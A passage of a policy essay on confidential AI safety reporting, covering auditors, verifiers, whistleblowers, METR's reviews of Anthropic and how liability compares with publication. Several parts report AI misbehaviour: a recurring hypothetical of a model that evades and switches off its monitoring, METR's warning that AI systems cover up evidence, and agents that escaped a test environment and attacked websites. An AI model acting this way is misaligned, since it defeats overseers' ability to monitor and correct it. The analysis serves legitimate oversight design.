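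The Commission can use Article 92 only when the documents it obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Neither article mentions questioning staff or inspecting offices, although the Commission can do both at large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. It is unclear whether Article 92 reaches a model that a company uses only in-house. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but according to its preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

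The state AI laws give regulators much weaker powers to check reports. Illinois's engrossed text requires the state's agency to receive internal-use summaries and keep them secure, but the act's provisions on developers do not let the agency demand test logs, question the people who ran the tests or try out the model. California's act does not grant these powers either. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask for more.

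State Attorneys General have general powers that partly fill the gap. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena records and question witnesses about matters within the office's jurisdiction. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. The Attorney General could therefore probably ask the developer for its logs without first suspecting a lie. It is less clear that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, could do the same.

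A subpoena is useful only if the records still exist, and none of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to keep the test results behind an internal-use summary. The five-year retention rule covers information that a developer redacts from documents it publishes. A company that routinely deletes logs after 90 days could lose the record of the failed test before anyone asked for it. A company generally has to stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation. A company that kept no logs might also struggle to show that its summary was reasonable.

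Even complete logs may mislead officials. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. It recommended protecting the tools that record what a model does as carefully as any other critical security system.

Officials also need enough expert staff to understand what they obtain. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they covered the whole AI Act and other work. The state laws set no minimum staffing level. As a rough guide to the labour involved, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up research at one company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An agency that examined four summaries a year from each of ten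 developers as closely would need more than 20 full-time experts. Many summaries would need less work than that, but a handful of officials still could not examine them all.

Illinois can pay for such a staff by charging each large developer a share of what the agency estimates it will cost to run the act. A developer can't take its money elsewhere if the regulator is tough, as it could with an auditor, so the charge doesn't give the agency a reason to be lenient.

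### Auditors whom the developer chooses

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include the duty to send internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. On a natural reading, the auditor has to check both that the company sent the summaries on time and that they are truthful. The rules on incident reports are in another section, so the audit does not cover them.

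The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, which should include the logs of the 200 tests. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Those restrictions protect trade secrets but would make it harder for the auditor to prove later what the logs contained.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The public could then learn that an auditor had found fault with a separate, confidential summary.

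The agency would not necessarily learn more, because the text gives it and the Attorney General access to the audit report with redactions. Officials who hold the confidential summary might therefore be unable to read the auditor's full account of what was wrong with it. The drafters may have intended the agency to have the unredacted report, since the same text exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency from public disclosure.

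An annual audit will often come too late to prevent harm. If the developer sent its false summary in February 2028 and released the model six weeks later, the auditor might not read the logs until the following winter. The audit could still support a penalty, and a company that expected a penalty would have a reason to be careful.

The larger concern is the auditor's honesty. Illinois prohibits a developer from making the auditor's payment depend on the result, and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The act's civil penalty applies to developers, so an auditor who approves a false summary would not face it.

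Economists tested this kind of arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires its more polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the normal system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, the researchers changed the rules:

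- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent staff repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in their chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures.

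Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. That suggests the problem was their working terms rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Independent staff could also repeat a smoke measurement with a probe in the same chimney. Repeating an AI test is harder, because a model can behave differently on two runs and the developer may have retrained it since the first test. Staff would need the original version of the model and would have to run the test a fair number of times.

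Illinois has adopted none of the Gujarat reforms. Its auditors will at least have to publish something, and an auditor that approved a summary that later proved false might lose other clients. But few companies qualify as large frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one client for being too strict could lose much of its business.

More official inspections may not be a substitute for honest auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues reported another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Those plants became only slightly more compliant. Inspectors who chose their own targets found more of the worst polluters, and the economists estimated that this approach cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. But those inspectors had some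 idea of where to look, and an official with 40 reassuring summaries would not.

### Verifiers with a federal licence

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of private check. In one, large frontier developers would hire an auditor each year, as in Illinois, but the audit would cover only whether a company had followed its published framework, not its confidential summaries.

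The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess how well the company controls catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only in-house. The verifier could demand records, systems and unredacted documents, and could speak to staff. If the company restricted the verifier's work in any important way, the verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report.

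The verifier's lead partner would certify that the verifier's report is accurate "and does not omit any material information". In the running example, a verifier that knew about the failed monitoring test would probably have to mention it, even if it agreed with the company that the test was flawed. Nobody would certify the company's quarterly summary, but officials could compare the two and ask why only one mentioned the test.

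The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill has several safeguards that Illinois lacks:

- The verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same moment, so the company could not ask for changes to a finished report before officials saw it.
- Officials could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat.
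- If a verifier learned that a statement in the developer's post-assessment report was no longer accurate, or was materially misleading, it would have seven days to report this.
- The department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose plan was materially misleading, or one that approved models that turned out to be inadequately controlled.
- Both the developer and the verifier would keep the supporting materials for at least five years, and officials could ask to see them unredacted.

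Revocation would give verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but only if someone discovered their mistakes. They would face little other pressure, because the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, and a victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might take on the work without this protection, but it would also mean that an overworked verifier might do a superficial assessment at little legal risk.

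Congress would also receive a yearly report on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. Numbers and independence could both be a problem, because many people qualified to assess frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to.

### Employees who know about the tests

At Ranbaxy, an insider told officials where to look. An engineer who ran the monitoring tests could do the same, but whether they would dare to depends partly on the law.

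California and Illinois protect *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling certain people about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting to them that the developer has broken the AI law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report, so a safety engineer who reasonably but wrongly concluded that a summary was false would still be protected.

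The definition leaves out people who might notice a false report. A paralegal drafted Cruise's crash report, but a paralegal at an AI company would probably not count as responsible for assessing incident risk. Outside contractors who run tests for a developer are not employees. General whistleblower laws may protect some of these people. New York's, section 740 of the Labor Law, is unusually broad and covers former employees and independent contractors, although they are generally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first.

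Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Both states protect disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to look into the problem. Illinois also protects disclosures to the state agency. Neither state's list includes journalists or outside auditors. Leaving out auditors is odd in Illinois, where the auditor will be on site with access to the logs. An engineer who told the auditor to look at test 147 would have to rely on some other law for protection.

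The engrossed Illinois text appears to contain another drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from public disclosure but refers to reports "made under Section 30", while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee deciding whether to risk their career by reporting might not want to rely on that.

Large developers in both states must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the reports quarterly, leaving out any officer or director the employee accuses. This process could stop a false summary before it reaches the state, and it would make it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing about the disputed test.

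The reporting and verification rules in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contain no protection for employees, although staff are expected to speak to verifiers. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on investors, but a false summary to a regulator is not necessarily such fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 to protect people who report AI risks to federal officials.

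Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to speak. An employee of an AI company may hold shares worth millions of dollars, which could lose value if the tip led to a scandal. The employee may also find it hard to get another job in a small industry. Rewards could offset some of these losses. The federal False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In their 2010 study of corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where these rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain some of the gap.

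In a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) had participants decide whether to report a manager whose rule-breaking benefited the firm and harmed the public. Financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report. Expecting to be judged by others encouraged reporting when they knew about the harm, but discouraged it when they were less aware of it. Confidential AI reports fit the second case, because the public does not know what the summary concealed and may see the employee as merely disloyal.

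None of the three state AI laws offers a reward. If California gave an employee who exposed one false summary 10% to 30% of the penalty, the range the Securities and Exchange Commission uses for tips about investor fraud, the employee would receive at most $300,000. That is probably too little to compensate a senior researcher for losing a career. The same percentages of a €600 million European fine would be €60 million to €180 million.

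### Outside evaluators whom the developer lets in

In August 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. That autumn METR, an outside evaluator, compared the public account of this risk with a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive internal data.

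Whether AI is speeding up AI research matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and when AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not seen the unredacted findings.

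In the public version of its report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

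METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic's public sentence would be hard to call false, since it matched the company's central estimate. Whether it was misleading is less clear, because readers could not tell that the company also thought the opposite was plausible. A court would probably give weight to the company's honest uncertainty and to its having shown METR the fuller version. The episode mainly shows that a small difference in wording can matter when an estimate is close to a threshold, and that the difference is hard to detect without both documents.

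The August report was a public document, not an internal-use summary. If Anthropic's summary to California for the same months discussed this question, outsiders cannot tell whether it used the public wording, the private wording or something else.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR did its wider study of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR's own description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could examine Anthropic's test results but not rerun the tests.

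Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. Part of the evidence is public. METR estimated from a combined score on many benchmarks that Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

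Readers of a redacted report cannot check the evidence that was removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

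METR's agreement with Anthropic limited the harm from redactions by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of an ordinary summary.

METR's other reviews had less trouble with redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that almost none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing,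 though it had less to remove because the reviewers had not seen the underlying data. The November study went deeper, and much of what it found was commercially valuable. Evaluators with deeper access may therefore be able to publish less of their evidence.

The developer also controls what an evaluator can examine. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the November study, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

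METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, so it avoided the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits. It did accept free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. Its funding comes from elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. METR still has a subtler conflict because it depends on companies for continued access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

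Evaluators can test the monitoring itself, which auditors may not think to do. In 2026 a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In the running example, an auditor with the logs could confirm that 199 tests recorded no evasion, but someone would have to attack the monitoring to learn whether it could have missed an evasion.

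Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to keep evidence from competitors than from a state agency that already holds confidential summaries. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read everything that METR read. It would be simpler for evaluators to send their unredacted reports to the agency that receives the summaries. The state laws do not require this, so for now it would need the developer's consent.

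## Can liability take the place of public scrutiny?

A government that keeps safety reports confidential relies on penalties to do what outside readers would otherwise do. For that to work, four things have to be true:

- officials who have the facts can recognise a false statement
- somebody will compare the statement with the facts
- the regulator will act on what it finds
- the penalty will cost the company more than it gained from the lie.

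If each of the first three held for 70% of false reports, independently of the others, only about a third of false reports would lead to a penalty of any size (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented California's SB 53 as a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" under which the largest AI companies would disclose information publicly. Lawmakers made the internal-use summaries confidential two months later, in amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

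### Whether the four assumptions hold

Officials with a test log can usually recognise a false number, and outsiders can do the same when a company publishes both a promise and a result. In August 2025 the developer xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

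An opinion such as "no material risk" is much harder to call false, and publishing the report does not remove that difficulty.

People cannot catch even an obvious falsehood if they never see it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. When a summary is confidential, journalists cannot read it and the Attorney General has little reason to suspect it is false, so enforcement depends mostly on whistleblowers. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot find out whether the developer has already reported the same incident or what it wrote.

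The regulator may also do nothing. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no similar duty to review internal-use summaries. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Ordinary readers are unlikely to be able to tell if the legislator who oversees the subject cannot.

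Lawyers and policy analysts with quite different views of regulation share this worry. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that reporting brings most of the burden and little of the benefit when the information is "locked away" in a state agency with limited authority. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, warns that the reporting duties, including the quarterly summaries, may become a formality that doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the risks.

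California's $1 million maximum penalty is too small to deter a large developer from a profitable lie. Damage to the developer's reputation can provide the missing deterrence only if the public hears about the lie, so the argument that liability can replace public scrutiny depends partly on that scrutiny.

Legislators who disagree about how to regulate AI have proposed oversight that goes beyond penalties. SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed that bill, wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate part of how companies train their models.

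### An allegation built from published documents

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, using only documents that OpenAI had published. The company had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman, its chief executive, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out special safeguards against high-risk models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

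OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Gallagher also found a tension in OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

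The Midas Project could make its case within days because the framework, the model's risk category and the safety report were all public. If OpenAI had kept the model in-house and described it only in an internal-use summary, the group would have had nothing to compare with the framework. A state official could have made the same comparison, but nobody outside the agency would have known whether one had.

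But publication did not settle the dispute. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Outsiders could show that OpenAI's reading of its own framework was questionable, but they could not check the tests behind its claim about the model's independence, which would require the power to demand the results.

### What outside readers add

Publication lets a regulator benefit from the unpaid work of people it could never hire. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, academics, sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and rival companies analysed it in public. Arnold and Llerena reproduce questions from the researcher Stephen Casper about how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and how their safeguards differed from those on released models. The short description requested on California's incident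 form would probably have answered few of these questions.

Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model appeared to meet the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must put safeguards in place before continuing development. Journalists also found things the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, a Reuters report linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

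These readers still depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to reveal. It let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

A published statement can also prompt a competitor to respond. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the same measure for Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explained that this was a response in kind and that companies rarely share such data. Researchers can now compare the two companies'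 progress. Similarly, Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents involving their own AI agents after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Publicity can expose a passive regulator or a weak law. Because the Hugging Face incident was public, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, had to explain at the August hearing why the incident fell below SB 53's threshold. The Attorney General announced an investigation. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked the state to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help the company by holding back competitors. If OpenAI had kept quiet, as the state's reading of the law would have allowed, none of this would have happened unless Hugging Face had traced the attack itself.

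According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 was meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future lawmaking. Penalties cannot replace public scrutiny as a source of that evidence. Even if they make every confidential report honest, researchers and legislators cannot learn from a summary that only a few state employees may read.

### A public filing that investors can sue over

American securities law already relies on companies to describe themselves truthfully and penalises those that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for what a company tells investors. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its first public share sale, states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Similarly, a state agency that keeps an internal-use summary on file does not vouch for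 its accuracy.

Securities law combines liability with publication so that investors can look for errors in a prospectus and sue over them. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers who lose money because of a material misstatement do not have to prove that the company knew it was false. The November draft proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If a false statement about safety reduced the value of those shares by a tenth from a price of $74, buyers would lose about $6.1 billion. California's maximum penalty for the same falsehood in a summary is $1 million, and only the Attorney General can seek it.

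*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, is an example of such checking. It compares three versions of Anthropic's Form S-1 registration statement. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It filed the third version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 10 November. According to Zinner and Beacon Bot, Anthropic announced in that version that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and removed a sentence stating that no current model exceeded the threshold.

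In a safety document for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns expected progress across future models. The newsletter found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public might have learned of the decision much later if the company had not been selling shares.

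A California official could compare the filing with Anthropic's confidential summary for the same period. There is no sign that the two conflict. But if a developer told investors that AI was greatly speeding up its research and told the state that the effect was modest, the official would know to ask about the discrepancy, as the European Commission did when WhatsApp's new terms contradicted what Facebook had told it. Investors would not know to ask because they would have only one of the documents.

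Securities law gives the public limited protection. A company that is not selling shares to the public need not file a prospectus, and section 11 compensates investors rather than people harmed by an AI model. Hiding a danger that a model poses to outsiders might even raise the company's share price for a while.

### What secrecy can protect

Some information is dangerous to publish, such as an account of how a model evaded its monitoring. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study to avoid speeding up its rivals. The redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, but they may also protect the public if the danger comes from AI progress outrunning people's ability to control it.

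Companies may also be more candid in private. Anthropic gave METR a fuller account of how close it was to its threshold than it gave the public, which is the best evidence from the AI industry that companies disclose more in confidence. But METR could not fine Anthropic or delay a release, and a company might be more guarded with a state agency that can refer its report to the Attorney General.

Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Publishing every company's reports would reduce this disadvantage, since no company could stay silent.

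Published reports can also be bland. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's original prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate, and that Anthropic had played down the danger of AI to sound like a normal company. Section 11 may encourage this style, because a company is less likely to be sued over a broad warning than over a precise claim.

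Anthropic's response to SB 53 may be another example. The company already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and a company might reasonably keep legally enforceable promises separate from voluntary goals. Still, a thinner framework is what one would expect if a company made fewer promises once the state could punish it for breaking them.

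Publication doesn't guarantee honesty either. Volkswagen's claim that its diesel cars met emissions limits was public for several years before researchers tested the cars on the road.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

A penalty for false or misleading statements makes a specific sentence riskier than a vague one. Suppose the developer whose model evaded its monitoring in one of 200 tests writes that a faulty monitor caused the result, and later learns that the model had switched the monitor off. It will have to defend a false statement. If it writes only that it tested the model's behaviour and found no material risk, there is less to disprove. A $600 million fine would give its lawyers a stronger reason to prefer the vague sentence than a $1 million fine would.

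The good-faith exception reduces this problem, as does a clause in California's act that lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, so it can report early without knowing everything. The state could also leave less room for vagueness by prescribing what each summary must contain. Gallagher cites a contrary view from the policy analyst Dean Ball, that the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. That is a better argument against dictating which tests a company runs than against requiring it to list the results.

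An honest admission can also hurt a company even if the public never learns of it. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, which could have forced the company to slow down once a model crossed certain thresholds. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Confidentiality would not have removed that pressure, because it came from the prospect of having to slow down.

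A developer might also avoid learning anything it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company required to report only the risk assessments it carries out has a reason to skip them or do them less thoroughly if no law sets a minimum standard for them. Heavier penalties for false summaries could strengthen that incentive.

Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by limiting how they could use honest reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines.

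The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The aviation agency may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years.

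NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people will admit mistakes when the risk is low but doesn't show how many they still conceal. It is also unclear how much of the success came from limiting penalties and how much from having NASA collect the reports. The system would not work well for policing a company's claims, because NASA collects the reports to learn about hazards and does not investigate whether each one is true, and a pilot has little to gain from inventing a mistake.

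Congress used a related approach for companies in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once the rules are in force, operators in fields such as energy and finance will have to report serious cyberattacks to a federal agency within 72 hours. Regulators generally may not take action against a company using information obtained solely from its report, and nobody may use the report as evidence in court. Investigators can still use the same facts if they find them another way, so a company cannot escape liability for an attack simply by reporting it. If a company fails to report, the agency can subpoena the information, and officials can use the company's response in an enforcement case.

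Neither limit protects a deliberate lie, and section 1001 applies to knowingly false statements in a report to the cyber agency. The limits are meant to make honest reporting safer without removing the penalties for lying. There is little evidence yet on whether this works for companies. In June 2026, four years after Congress passed the cyber law, Khan noted that there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

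The state AI laws give developers less protection than the cyber law does. They keep summaries from the public, but they do not appear to stop an Attorney General from using a candid summary as evidence that the company broke its own framework. A developer therefore has to weigh the penalty for lying against the legal risk of telling the truth. A rule like the cyber law's would reduce that legal risk, and the state could still obtain and use the developer's logs.

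### Publishing part of a report, or publishing it later

Legislatures do not have to choose between full secrecy and immediate publication. The table compares four compromises.

| Option | Who could check a company's claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a redacted summary and give the agency the full text | Anyone, for the parts that remain | The developer may remove the important parts |
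| Publish the full summary after a delay | Anyone, once the delay ends | The harm may come first |
| Publish anonymised findings | Only officials | No company's reputation is at stake |
| Publish a record of the agency's own checks | Only officials, but the public can see whether they check | A count of checks does not show how thorough they were |

Redaction is the easiest to introduce, because SB 53 already allows it in published documents and requires developers to explain what they removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers publishing and redacting the company's risk reports and having outsiders review them, so at least one developer has a procedure it could adapt.

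A company may redact whatever might embarrass it. Khan examined OpenAI's proposals for a federal law and found their grounds for redaction "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends specifying what each report must contain, filing an unredacted copy with the regulator, and appointing someone to rule on disputed redactions. An official could then compare the two versions and order the company to restore a passage, but would need to know enough about AI to judge whether a claimed security risk was real.

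Publishing even a heavily redacted summary would make some lies riskier. Suppose the law required developers to publish how many monitoring tests they ran and in how many the model evaded monitoring, but let them withhold how it did so. The developer in the example would have to report 200 tests and one evasion, or lie in a document that its own engineers could read. An engineer who had never seen a confidential summary could then spot the false number.

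Delayed publication protects information while it is most sensitive. A developer that hid a failed test for the six weeks before a release would still have to expect researchers to read its summary a year later and compare it with how the model had behaved. Former employees could read it too. The prospect of publication might deter some lies, but it would not stop a dangerous release if the company lied anyway.

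The length of the delay also affects enforcement. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty under a statute, and it is unclear whether that year would start when the developer filed a false summary or when officials discovered the falsehood. If it started at filing, a summary published after 12 months would reach the public just as the state's time to sue ran out. The legislature could avoid this by setting a longer time limit in the AI law.

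Anonymised reports suit aviation better than frontier AI. America has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but Khan counts roughly five frontier AI companies, so readers could often guess which one had reported an unusual incident. When they could not, the report might still help researchers understand the risk, but it would put no pressure on the company to be truthful. Arnold and Llerena nevertheless favour letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, to avoid punishing those that look hardest for problems.

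Each year, an agency could publish how many summaries it received, compared with test logs, asked developers to correct, and referred to the Attorney General. These figures would reveal almost no company secrets. Legislators who saw a row of zeros would know that nobody was checking. New York and Illinois already tell their agencies to include other relevant information in their yearly reports, so officials there could probably publish these figures without a new law.
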